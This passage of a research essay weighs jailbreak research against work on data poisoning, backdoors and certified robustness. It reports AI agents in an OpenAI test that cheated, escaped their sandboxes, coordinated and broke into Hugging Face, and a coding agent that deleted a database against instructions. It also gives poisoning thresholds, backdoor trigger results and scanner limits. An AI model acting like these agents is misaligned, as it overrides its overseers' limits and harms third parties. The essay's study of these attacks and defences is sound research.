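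A criminal could claim legal protection by posing as a researcher. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities and nonprofits could vouch for the people they let in and take responsibility for any misuse. Anyone who broke the rules would lose the protection. But the company couldn't be the only judge of good faith, the way Meta and Anthropic were under their existing policies. The companies' promises couldn't protect anyone from criminal charges, which matters most for tests that might generate illegal images.

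After reading an early draft of the proposal, OpenAI expanded its safe harbor for conventional security research to include research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety. Longpre and colleagues thought it was still unclear which activities this protected.

Since then, bounties have been the best-documented form of permission. A bounty removes the fear of a ban, but the company chooses what people may test and may also demand secrecy, as OpenAI does in its biological program. A safe harbor like the one Longpre and colleagues proposed would let researchers choose the subject and publish after the agreed delay. Bounties therefore give companies more influence over topics and findings than a safe harbor would.

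Still, a broad safe harbor probably wouldn't move researchers back to poisoning or certified robustness. It would mostly protect research that the terms forbid, so the likely result is more jailbreak papers, on a wider range of harms.

### Attacks, criticism and open models

There is good evidence that companies haven't silenced academics. The GCG paper, which had co-authors at Google DeepMind, reported that its attack worked on Google's chatbot, Bard. Longpre and colleagues also found that most independent testing focused on models from Meta and OpenAI, two of the companies with the most money to spend on academic research. But published jailbreaks don't rule out that company money influenced which topics academics chose, because a company that paid academics to find jailbreaks would get the same papers.

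Company employees have also criticized the field in public, as Rando and Carlini did in 2026 while working for Anthropic. This is somewhat better evidence on topics, because Rando's complaint about routine jailbreak papers counts against the view that companies want as many of them as possible. But neither criticized what Anthropic funds or whom it hires, so their freedom to write about academic habits doesn't show that an employee could safely blame an employer. Carlini's dispute with Google DeepMind's leaders over publication also suggests that an employer's rules can greatly affect findings.

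Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the strongest answer to the worry that researchers need a company's permission. Longpre and colleagues say that researchers liked Meta's Llama models partly because they could attack them on their own computers without losing an account. Schwinn and colleagues prefer open models because other people can reproduce the results. The Canadian-funded study, *A Systematic Investigation of RL-Jailbreaking in LLMs*, used only open models to limit misuse, and it also left out the successful jailbreaks. Meta reserved the right to revoke access even to Llama 2, but in practice taking back a downloaded model is much harder than closing an account.

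Open models make it hard to argue that companies control what academics study by controlling access to models, but they don't reduce any influence companies have through grants or jobs. They also help some kinds of research more than others. Someone who downloads a finished model can look for jailbreaks the same day, and can plant a backdoor by training the model a little further. Poisoning during the original training remains as hard to study as before, because it requires training data and computing power that a finished model doesn't provide.

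## Incidents and surveys as measures of deployed risk

If researchers turned to jailbreaks because of risks in deployed systems, records of real attacks should show what people have done with jailbreaks. Several databases collect reports of harm from AI systems, and chatbot companies publish accounts of the misuse they catch. Their definitions of an incident differ, so the totals are easy to misread.

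### What the databases count

The AI Incident Database, a community project that collects reports from journalists, users and researchers, held 1,366 distinct incidents in March 2026, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). It accepts reports of any alleged harm involving an AI system, whether or not anyone attacked the system.

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) compares part of this database with academic research. Of 319 incidents involving AI vendors up to 2024, discrimination and toxic content made up 26 percent, system failures and limitations 25 percent, and misinformation 15 percent. Model theft and adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a model) accounted for less than 10 percent. But more than half of 359 AI security and safety papers published at four leading security conferences between 2020 and 2024 were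 about adversarial examples, poisoning or model extraction.

This gives some support to researchers who left the older subjects, since those subjects made up a much larger share of the literature than of the reported harm. It doesn't show that jailbreaks were a better subject to study, because a chatbot can spread false information without an attacker, and most of the misinformation incidents would probably have happened without jailbreaks.

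The choice of source can determine what an incident count measures. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) checks a list of security risks against 7,714 incidents, 6,639 of which have a usable label. Of the labeled incidents, 6,297 come from public databases of software vulnerabilities and only 342 from a database of AI harms and controversies. A vulnerability record describes a flaw that somebody found, often before any attacker did, so a count of the whole collection would mostly measure known flaws rather than harm.

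A similar problem affects ATLAS, the nonprofit MITRE's public collection of case studies of attacks on AI. *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020) had called for such a collection, and proposed that academics register each new type of attack they published. ATLAS includes exercises by researchers as well as real incidents, so a topic popular with academics can have many case studies even if the attacks have had few victims.

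It is sometimes unclear whether an attack took place. Musser and colleagues give the example of someone whose sunglasses make a face recognition system less accurate. This is an evasion attack only if the person wore them to avoid being recognized, rather than to block the sun.

### Many demonstrations, few attackers

The best recent incident count, *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), covers 253 reports of AI agents causing harm or serving an attacker between January 2025 and October 2026. Wang, Alam and colleagues used AI systems to check each report against the most detailed source available, and corrected 76 of them. One headline had blamed an AI agent for deleting a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster's investigation blamed human error.

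That left 199 incidents that met their criteria. Researchers had demonstrated 89 of these on commercial products, and 76 of the 89 were prompt injections. Another 72 had caused harm in the wild, and only two of those were prompt injections. Sixty-two of the 72 involved no attacker. In July 2025, for example, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a customer's production database, although the customer had repeatedly told it to change nothing without permission.

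Prompt injection made up 85 percent of the demonstrations but about 3 percent of the harm. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) describes a similar imbalance between the extensive academic literature on AI agent security and the relatively few documented incidents. It still recommends preparing for such attacks because a successful one could do a lot of damage.

The gap between demonstrations and harm weakens the claim that research on prompt injection followed the damage, but a threat can also be rare because people have worked on it. Wang and colleagues rebuilt many of the incidents offline and ran five current models on them. When an agent had to resist planted instructions, 0 to 28 percent of sessions ended in harm, depending on the model, compared with 20 to 31 percent when there was no attacker. Some of the reported injections worked only on older or weaker models. If developers fixed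 those weaknesses because researchers had demonstrated them, the research partly explains why there are few victims.

Agents did worst when the attacker had tampered with a tool or software package they relied on. In those replications, the five models caused harm in 49 to 73 percent of sessions. This attack resembles a backdoor, since the victim installs something from a supplier and has no reason to distrust it, but it isn't strictly one because the hidden behavior is in the tool instead of the model.

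The catalog can't show how prompt injection compares with the other attacks. Wang and colleagues left out every incident that would require model training to reproduce, which excludes training-time poisoning. They also left out agents with a malicious owner and counted only harm that an agent caused by using a tool, so the catalog wouldn't include a case where someone jailbroke a chatbot to get instructions for a weapon.

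### What companies report about misuse

The main evidence on jailbreaks by real criminals comes from the AI companies, because they have the records of what users typed. Google reported in January 2025 that government-backed hackers had tried to get around the safeguards of its Gemini chatbot, mostly with simple methods or jailbreaks copied from the internet, and had failed. In November 2025 Anthropic reported a much more serious case. Hackers it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its coding agent against about 30 organizations and broken into a small number of them. They got the model to cooperate partly by pretending to work for a security firm.

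The Anthropic case strongly supports the argument that jailbreak research addresses a deployed risk, but the attack differed from the jailbreaks in most papers. The attackers needed a model to work through a long series of tasks, whereas a standard benchmark checks whether the model answers a single forbidden request.

Outsiders can't work out how common such cases are, because companies choose which cases to publish and rarely report how many attempts they saw or missed. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* describes OpenAI's reports on malicious use as a step in the right direction, but recommends sharing enough data for external researchers to study the harm themselves.

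### Attacks that nobody reports

Jailbreaks are probably the easiest attacks to find out about, because the people who discover them often want the credit. Soon after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator announced that he had jailbroken it. VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* reports that Anthropic denied this, saying his examples didn't prove a real bypass of the model's core safeguards. The dispute was on the public record within days, although nobody had shown that the alleged jailbreak had harmed anyone.

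A successful backdoor becomes a known incident only if someone uses the trigger, someone else notices that the model did something wrong, an investigator traces what looks like an ordinary error to tampering, and the company makes the finding public. If, as an invented example, each step had an even chance of happening, only about one backdoor in 16 would become known.

An empty record would then be fairly good evidence against a large number of backdoors but weak evidence against a small number. If attackers had planted 50, there would be a 4 percent chance that none had been discovered. If they had planted 10, the chance would be 52 percent. A single backdoor in a leading model could affect a great many users, so ruling out 50 wouldn't show that the risk is small.

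This doesn't mean backdoors are common. There would also be no reports if nobody had planted any, and treating a lack of reports as a sign of hidden attacks could justify research on almost anything. The even odds are a guess. If attackers rarely use their triggers, the true figure could be far below one in 16, and even fewer backdoors would appear in the record.

Jailbreak reports are also biased, but in two directions. Researchers' announcements exaggerate the harm, since most describe jailbreaks that had no victim. Criminals who find a jailbreak have strong reasons to keep it secret, so the misuse that matters most is underrepresented.

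### What practitioners saw and feared

Surveys can pick up attacks that never reached the press. Kumar and his colleagues at Microsoft interviewed 28 organizations and asked which attack would affect them most.

| Attack | Organizations choosing it |
|---|---|
| Poisoning | 10 |
| Model stealing | 6 |
| Model inversion (recovering private data from a model) | 4 |
| Backdoors | 4 |
| Membership inference | 3 |
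| Adversarial examples | 2 |

The answers add up to 29, although each organization was supposed to choose one. Fourteen were poisoning or backdoors, and two were adversarial examples, the most popular research subject at the time. Kumar and colleagues thought people might have had poisoning in mind because of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users had taught to post offensive messages in 2016. Most of the organizations were in security-sensitive fields, and only five said they had a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning. The answers show what worried people before ChatGPT, but they are poor evidence of the attacks people were facing.

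*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 139 practitioners, 24 of whom said that someone had circumvented one of their AI systems. Only five of them described an attack on machine learning itself, three of them evasion and two poisoning. The rest described data breaches or ordinary hacking, or gave too little detail to classify.

Even the five cases are doubtful. Two of the evasion cases were self-driving cars that misread images, and the people who reported them weren't sure anyone had caused the errors on purpose. In the clearer poisoning case, employees of a partner company, not hackers, stalled or sabotaged the labeling of training data for a system they thought would replace them.

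Grosse and colleagues asked an open question about security challenges before naming any attack. Seven answers mentioned poisoning, three evasion and one model stealing. Many more were about ordinary security or data handling. About 14 practitioners said poisoning was irrelevant to them because outsiders couldn't reach their training data. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) similarly attributes the low concern in earlier surveys to companies giving outsiders little access to their models.

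Language models changed both conditions. Anyone can send an input to a public chatbot, which strengthens the case for studying jailbreaks. Developers who train on text from the open web can't claim that outsiders have no access to their data, which strengthens the case for studying poisoning. The reasons practitioners gave in 2022 for not being worried therefore don't favor one subject over the other now.

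Companies' rules for reporting flaws give a newer, indirect measure of their concerns. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* covers policies up to August 2025. Data poisoning was eligible in six of the seven cases where a policy mentioned it, prompt injection in 10 of 14, and jailbreaks in three of 11. Google explained that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely. A company may therefore exclude jailbreaks because they are hard to fix, even if it considers them dangerous.

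### When the safeguards carry the load

The best argument for jailbreak research doesn't depend on there having been many incidents. Once a model can give serious help with a weapon or a cyberattack, the danger depends on how well the developer can keep that help from the wrong people. The developer could remove the ability, but the knowledge that helps an attacker break into a network also helps the network's owner repair it, so the developer keeps the ability and relies on safeguards. Someone who finds a hole in those safeguards before an attacker does may prevent a kind of disaster that has never happened.

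Anthropic's recent releases fit this description. Its *System Card* (June 9, 2026) covers two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to the DeepLearning.AI article *Behold Mythos!*, Anthropic didn't design Mythos 5 to be safe for general use and at first released it only to selected partners. Anthropic sold Fable 5 to the public with extra precautions, which it warns are imperfect.

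Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 1, 2026) describes a single model in two forms. The public form has additional safeguards that block certain biology and cybersecurity tasks. A universal jailbreak of the public form would therefore give any customer much of the capability Anthropic reserves for approved users.

OpenAI reached a similar point on the same day. *Path to Astra* (2026) rates Astra as OpenAI's first model with a "Critical" level of cyber ability. By OpenAI's definition, this means that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI concluded that it needed stronger safeguards during development and before release. It also limited the most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers, according to Axios'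 *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

OpenAI's tests show why a high refusal rate may not be enough. Astra refused 91.5 percent of prohibited requests in cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The National CIO Review's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Reaches ‘Critical’ Cybersecurity Level*. If each attempt were independent, an attacker who tried five times would have a 36 percent chance of getting past Astra's refusals at least once, compared with 93 percent for Sol. With 20 attempts, the chance for Astra would rise to 83 percent. Real attempts aren't independent, and a company can close the account of someone who keeps trying, but the worst case still matters more than the average.

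There is some evidence that models can pass this kind of testing. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic launches derivative version of Mythos model with Claude Fable 5* reports that more than 1,000 hours of outside attacks and bounty testing found no universal jailbreak. That is reassuring, though a determined government could spend far longer.

The safeguard argument justifies jailbreak research in 2026 better than it explains why researchers turned to it in 2023. OpenAI gave no model its "Critical" rating until September 2026, more than three years after jailbreak papers began to multiply. Some researchers probably foresaw the danger, and they may have started early because methods take years to develop, but OpenAI's later rating can't confirm their motives.

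The argument also covers only part of the jailbreak literature. It applies to attacks that get real help with biology or hacking from the most capable models, but it does little to justify papers that get an old model to produce an insult.

If everything depends on the safeguards, it matters whether someone built a way around them before the model was finished, so the argument also supports research on backdoors. A model with a backdoor that switched off its refusals could pass 1,000 hours of jailbreak testing, because none of the testers would know the trigger. In laboratory studies, a few hundred poisoned examples were enough to create a backdoor, which makes this possibility harder to dismiss.

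### Agents that broke out of their tests

In the most widely covered incident of 2026, some AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. To test the hacking abilities of several models, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents in July in sandboxes that it meant to isolate from one another and from the internet. The incident involved no jailbreak by a user and no known poisoning.

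Wang and colleagues summarize the August report by METR, a research organization that read the agents' messages and records. Some agents had been given an impossible task and looked for a way to cheat. They found a route through OpenAI's internal store of software packages, where they noticed other active agents. One opened a message board and asked for help. About 1,200 agents then exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face reported that the agents had reached internal datasets and service credentials and had moved through several of its internal clusters over a weekend.

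Wang and colleagues tested how easily such cooperation begins. They ran 70 agents in separate containers and gave half of them a task they couldn't finish without a key held by another agent. When a settings file listed a shared message board, 11 of the 35 agents without their key posted requests on it, the first after about a minute. When the file listed a read-only site instead, none did. In another run, the researchers added a rule against messaging other agents, and 39 of 50 agents without their key posted anyway. No agent passed on a key, and the researchers didn't attempt the escape from the sandbox, so the experiment reproduces only the start of what happened in July.

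A news article reposted on US Representative Ted Lieu's office website describes another case, in which a Meta model hacked a third party's system after an outside testing company misconfigured its internet access. Wang and colleagues report that the Australian government opened an investigation in September after an OpenAI agent got into government health portals.

A filter that catches forbidden requests would have done little in the Hugging Face case, because no user made one. Checking the training data for poison would probably not have helped either. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a broader response, linking the incident and Astra's abilities to stronger monitoring, alignment and containment throughout training. Axios reports that the safety work on Astra aimed to stop both malicious users and unauthorized actions by the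 model.

The breach isn't strictly deployed risk, since it happened in a test with no human attacker, and it isn't clearly adversarial machine learning, since the models were doing the attacking. But a funder deciding what to support next has no reason to respect those boundaries. The breach equally weakens the claim that jailbreak research simply tracks danger and the claim that poisoning is the obvious neglected alternative. In hindsight, Open Philanthropy's 2025 call, which expressed interest in inputs that accidentally trigger bad behavior, looks better aimed than a jailbreak bounty.

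### How experts ranked the research

Shortly before that call closed, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, asked researchers where money would do the most good. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) reports the answers of 53 people, out of 515 invited, who responded between December 2024 and March 2025. About half were academics. Each rated only the areas they knew, from 1 to 5, on importance and tractability. Importance was whether solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. Tractability was whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant progress. *Expert Survey* multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score and ranked the 76 areas with enough ratings.

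| Research area | Rank | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defending against poisoning and backdoors | 36 | 3.75 | 3.75 | 14.06 |
| Defending against jailbreaks and prompt injections | 51 | 3.75 | 3.25 | 12.19 |
| Detecting modified models or poisoned data | 52 | 4.00 | 3.00 | 12.00 |
| Formal verification of AI systems | 54 | 3.82 | 3.09 | 11.80 |
| Adversarial robustness to perturbations | 65 | 3.25 | 3.00 | 9.75 |

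The survey gives the critics only weak support. It ranked poisoning defenses 15 places above jailbreak defenses, but just four people rated each, and the two had the same average importance rating. The gap comes entirely from tractability and would disappear if two of the four raters had given jailbreak defenses one more point. The survey was anonymous, so nobody can check whether poisoning researchers were rating their own subject.

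The ratings for detecting poisoned data fit the cost explanation. Raters thought it slightly more important than defending against jailbreaks but doubted that $10 million would achieve much. The gap between its importance and tractability ratings was among the largest in the survey, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest that most areas with such gaps need larger programs lasting several years. Every foundation with a modest budget could therefore reasonably pass over it.

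Robustness to perturbations, the field's main subject before 2022, scored lowest of the five. Certified robustness was not listed separately, and the area covering vision systems received too few ratings to be ranked. With only four raters, one skeptic could have pulled the score down, but nothing here suggests that these experts regretted the move away from image classifiers.

The survey's raters were more interested in subjects outside the dispute. Forecasting new abilities ranked first and testing for dangerous ones second. Overseeing and monitoring agents ranked fourth, and the nine people who rated it agreed unusually closely. The agents broke into Hugging Face about 16 months after the survey closed.

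## Experiments and theory on poisoning, backdoors and certified robustness

If incentives drew researchers away from poisoning, backdoors and certified robustness, the harm depends on how valuable more work on those subjects would have been. Poisoning research has produced some alarming results since 2023, and defenders can now detect certain backdoors fairly well. Certified robustness has an elegant theory, but it is hard to apply to chatbot output.

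### Getting poison into the training data

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) called the data poisoning literature "exceptionally vast" and wrote that hundreds of papers covered each of several questions, such as how much damage poison could do and how to hide it. These papers assumed that the attacker could alter the training data, and few researchers had asked how. The streetlight effect may therefore have shaped poisoning research before jailbreaks became popular, since it is much easier to poison a dataset on one's own computer than to find a way to alter someone else's dataset.

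Carlini and colleagues found that an attacker could tamper with ten popular datasets. Many image datasets are lists of links, and whoever controls a linked website can change the picture after the list comes out. Some of the websites were for sale, and for $60 an attacker could have controlled 0.01 percent of LAION-400M, a collection of captioned images. That is about 40,000 pictures, and earlier experiments had shown that this share is enough for some attacks. Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack of this kind. They warned the datasets' maintainers, and six of the ten datasets now include a check that reveals whether a file has changed since the maintainers compiled the list.

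Developers heavily filter the text they use to train language models. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how much of the text outsiders post in website comment sections would end up in a training set. They inserted text into saved copies of pages and posted nothing online. About 3.4 percent of pages had comments, 71.9 percent of the inserted comments survived the conversion to plain text, and 5.5 percent of the remaining pages passed the filters. Multiplying the three gives about 0.13 percent, so an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the final data.

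Graf and colleagues think automated posting could do that. But their estimate comes from one openly published set of filters, and a company's own filters could be stricter or looser. The same method showed that text in automatically placed online advertisements wouldn't get through, so developers can also use this research to learn which threats they can ignore.

### A fixed number of documents

The target of 250 documents comes from the best-known recent result on poisoning. Researchers had usually assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1 percent. On that assumption, larger models would be safer because they train on more data. An attacker who needed 0.1 percent of the data for a model trained on 260 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of one) would have to supply 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each.

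Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models from scratch at four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, each on the amount of text usually considered best for its size. They randomly mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the text to plant a backdoor that makes a model write gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appears. They trained 72 models in total, including repeats and extra runs that varied the amount of clean text.

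The attack failed with 100 documents and worked at every model size with 250, although the largest models had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the tokens for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016 percent for a 13-billion-parameter one. Souly and colleagues measured success by how improbable the model's text was. They considered an increase of 50 on their scale noticeable degradation, and the trigger increased the score by more than 200.

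In their smaller experiments, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than the percentage. In one, the backdoor made a model switch from English to German. In another, they poisoned the later training stage that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, and the backdoor made it comply. There, the number of poisoned examples needed hardly changed when they increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. *SilentCall* (2026) reports the same pattern for backdoors in agents, but when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the agent misbehaved even without the trigger, which would reveal the attack.

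The 250-document result doesn't show that an attacker could cause serious harm with so few documents. Making a model produce gibberish is a nuisance, and the backdoor that produced harmful answers required access to the later training data, which developers choose more carefully than web text. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether a backdoor from the initial training survives realistic safety training. When they continued training the language-switching model on clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened. Their largest model was far smaller than the leading commercial ones, and they left open whether more complex behavior requires more poisoned data.

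### From gibberish to a harmful command

In October 2026, Hu, Hu and colleagues took up two of these questions in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned only the initial training data, then used clean versions of the later training stages to turn the models into agents that use a computer. The planted behavior was much more serious than gibberish. When the agent saw the trigger, it would issue a command to download and run a program of the attacker's choosing.

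The backdoor remained after the clean training. Hu and colleagues found that it worked best when the trigger was ordinary text that might already be on the user's computer. Given 32 attempts at each test prompt, the largest agent, with 4 billion parameters, issued the command at least once on 92.7 percent of the prompts. With a rare string of characters as the trigger, it did so on only 10.5 percent. The poisoned models almost never issued the command without the trigger, and they did about as well as clean models on ability tests, so ordinary testing would not reveal the backdoor.

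Counting an attack as successful if any of 32 attempts succeeds is reasonable, because an agent in use may encounter the trigger many times, but it produces high success rates. If attempts were independent, an agent that issued the command only 8 percent of the time would score about 93 percent. Hu and colleagues report single-attempt rates separately.

The amount of poison also matters. Hu and colleagues got these results by poisoning 0.1 percent of 100 billion tokens, which would be about 500,000 documents, based on their report that 0.0005 percent was 2,500. With 2,500 documents and the rare trigger, the agent issued the command on 1.4 percent of prompts, in an experiment they ran only once. They didn't test these smaller amounts with the more effective trigger. So 250 documents may be plenty to make a model produce gibberish but far too few to make it reliably issue a harmful command.

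Hu and colleagues expect larger models to be at least as vulnerable as smaller ones, because the success rate with the ordinary trigger rose from 13.1 percent at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9 percent at 1.7 billion and 92.7 percent at 4 billion. Graf and colleagues found the opposite in a different test. They poisoned models to favor one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus, then gave them clean instruction training. At 0.1 percent poison, the smallest model kept about 40 percent of the bias, while the largest, with 1.3 billion parameters, kept under 15 percent.

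The difference may come from the behavior they planted, since clean training could affect a specific command and a mild preference differently. It may also come from the amount of training data. Graf and colleagues gave larger models more text, as developers do, while Hu and colleagues gave every model the same 100 billion tokens. Souly and colleagues had criticized an earlier study for using the same amount at every size. Settling the disagreement would probably require much larger models, so cost is again a problem.

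### Removing and detecting backdoors

In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues reported in *Sleeper Agents*, a study from Anthropic, that safety training does not reliably remove backdoors, which makes poisoning a greater concern. They built models that produced harmful text only when the prompt contained a trigger, such as a particular year. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the behavior could persist through standard safety training and even adversarial training, which in some cases taught the models to recognize the trigger more precisely. A developer might then see fewer failures in testing and wrongly conclude that the model was safe.

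Hubinger and colleagues planted the backdoors themselves after initial training, so their study is evidence about how long a backdoor lasts, not how easily an outsider could plant one. Hu and colleagues provided some of the missing evidence two years later, but only in small models.

Later work made removal look less hopeless. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a form of adversarial training that targets the model's internal calculations instead of its prompts, and that improved removal without knowledge of the trigger. It also describes simple detectors that use a model's internal activity to spot when a sleeper agent is about to misbehave. Given one harmful case and one normal case, they rated the harmful one as more suspicious over 99 percent of the time. The detectors were tested in controlled experiments on backdoors that researchers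 had planted themselves.

*LLM Forensics* (2026), a study from Inria Paris, examined models with up to 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German when they encountered a trigger. Some of the models' internal features detected the trigger almost perfectly but didn't necessarily control the language switch. Suppressing other features stopped the switch.

In February 2026, Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* introduced a scanner for backdoors that doesn't require knowing the trigger or the planted behavior. Backdoored models tend to repeat fragments of the examples that poisoned them, so the scanner collects these fragments and ranks them as possible triggers, partly by whether they dominate the model's attention and make its output unusually predictable. An inexact trigger can be enough to reveal a backdoor, because part of a trigger often activates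 it.

*Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that the scanner caught 36 of 41 models with backdoors that always produce the same output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false alarm rate could be as high as about 20 percent. If it were 5 percent, a company that scanned 10,000 models, 10 of them with backdoors, would find about nine of the ten and get about 500 false alarms. Microsoft recommends the scanner as part of a wider defense. It needs the model's files, so outsiders can't use it on a model they can only query, and it works less well when the trigger leads to varied output.

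Poisoning doesn't always involve a trigger. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) took a publicly released scanner that tries to reconstruct triggers and ran it on 18 models poisoned to produce biased content on particular tasks. The scanner flagged none of them and gave them a slightly lower median score than the clean models. There was no trigger to find, although the text the scanner extracted from all 18 models contained pieces of the biased content. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) makes the same point about trigger reconstruction in general, and adds that the search is unstable in language models even when a trigger exists.

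A scanner can also produce a useful clue without finding the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested its method on a public copy of one of the sleeper agents, whose trigger contained the word "deployment". The method ranked phrases about deployment first, though none of them set off the backdoor. A person reading that list would have a good idea of where to look next, but an automatic test that only checked whether the phrases set off the backdoor would pass the model as clean.

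### Who wrote the poisoning studies

Several of these studies came from leading AI companies or governments, more than one would expect if sponsors had simply neglected poisoning and backdoors.

| Study | Authors' institutions | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues, 2023 | Google, Google DeepMind, ETH Zurich, NVIDIA, Robust Intelligence | Getting poison into datasets |
| *Sleeper Agents*, 2024 | Led by Anthropic | Whether backdoors survive safety training |
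| Souly and colleagues, 2025 | UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, Alan Turing Institute, University of Oxford, ETH Zurich | How much poison an attacker needs |
| Microsoft, 2026 | Microsoft | Scanning for backdoors |
| Graf and colleagues, 2026 | University of Washington, Allen Institute for AI | Whether poison survives filtering |
| Hu and colleagues, 2026 | Anthropic and its fellows program, with three universities and the company Deeptune | Harmful commands in agents |

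Anthropic pays bounties for universal jailbreaks, but its staff worked on three of these six studies. Several leading researchers on the study by Souly and colleagues came from the UK AI Security Institute, whose grants suit jailbreak research well. The team also acknowledges support from the British government and used publicly funded supercomputers for some of the work. It is therefore hard to argue that the main sponsors of jailbreak research ignored poisoning.

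But a few people account for much of this work. Carlini is an author of three of the six studies, and Rando and Jagielski of two each. In the study by Souly and colleagues, Rando designed and ran the experiments on the largest models with advice from two Anthropic researchers. A field with a few well-supported experts can produce excellent papers and still be too small, especially if students can't afford to join it.

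The model sizes fit the cost explanation. Graf and colleagues, from a university and a nonprofit institute, trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, and the largest took about nine hours on four machines. The study with Anthropic and government authors trained models of up to 13 billion. Graf and colleagues' study alone is not enough to show that other researchers outside the companies also kept working on poisoning in small models.

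### Thirteen broken defenses

Certified robustness became attractive because researchers kept breaking defenses that had seemed to work. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined 13 defenses, almost all for image classifiers, that had recently appeared at the leading machine learning conferences. They defeated all 13 with adaptive attacks, meaning attacks designed for each particular defense. Most of the defenses gave no protection, and the others gave less than claimed.

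Almost no published defenses had faced adaptive attacks in 2017, but nearly all had by 2020. However, authors often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defense without adapting it to their own. Tramèr and colleagues broke 13 defenses with simpler attacks than the authors had tried. They chose the 13 to illustrate different ideas, so the result doesn't mean that every defense of the period was worthless. All but one of the author teams acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the other didn't reply.

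Adversarial training held up better. Several researchers had combined it with their own defenses, and Tramèr and colleagues found that many of these combinations were less robust than adversarial training alone. Progress has been slow since then, as Carlini and Rando and colleagues have complained. Adversarial training also doesn't guarantee robustness against attacks that nobody has tried.

### What a certificate guarantees

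A certificate covers every attack within its limit, including attacks that nobody has invented. One of the best-known ways to obtain one for a large image classifier is randomized smoothing, which turns an ordinary classifier into one with a guarantee:

1. Make many copies of the image and add random noise to each. The noise follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) whose standard deviation is σ, so a larger σ means more noise.
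2. Have the classifier label every copy, and return the most common label.
3. From the counts, calculate p, a cautious lower limit on how often the classifier gives that label to noisy copies. It must be above one half.
4. Calculate the radius R = σΦ⁻¹(p). Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the average at which a share p of a normal distribution lies below.

An attacker can't change the most common label if the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values is less than R. The method estimates p from a sample, so the guarantee has a small chance of error, which the user chooses in advance.

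The formula follows from treating the noisy copies as a cloud centered on the image. The classifier labels at least a share p of the cloud correctly, and the cloud moves with the image when the attacker shifts it. In the worst case, a flat boundary separates correct from incorrect labels, with a share p of the cloud on the correct side. This boundary lies σΦ⁻¹(p) from the center. If the attacker moves the image a distance d straight toward it, the correctly labeled share falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), which stays above one half until d reaches R.

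With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28, so R is about 0.64. If the attacker moves the image by 0.4, the classifier still gives the right label to at least 68 percent of the noisy copies, so the answer doesn't change.

| Noise, σ | Lower limit, p | Radius, R |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 1.16 |
| 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.52 |

The last row shows why adding noise has limits. Doubling the noise would double the radius if the classifier stayed equally reliable, but noisier pictures are harder to recognize. If doubling the noise lowers p from 0.9 to 0.7, the radius shrinks.

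A radius of 0.64 is also small for a realistic picture. A 224 by 224 color image has 150,528 values, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The field's standard exercise lets an attacker change every value by up to 8/255. Using that whole allowance would move the image a Euclidean distance of about 12.2, or 19 times the radius. This certificate would therefore cover only a small part of the attacks in the standard exercise, which is itself much narrower than what an attacker with a printed sticker could do.

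### Why text has no obvious radius

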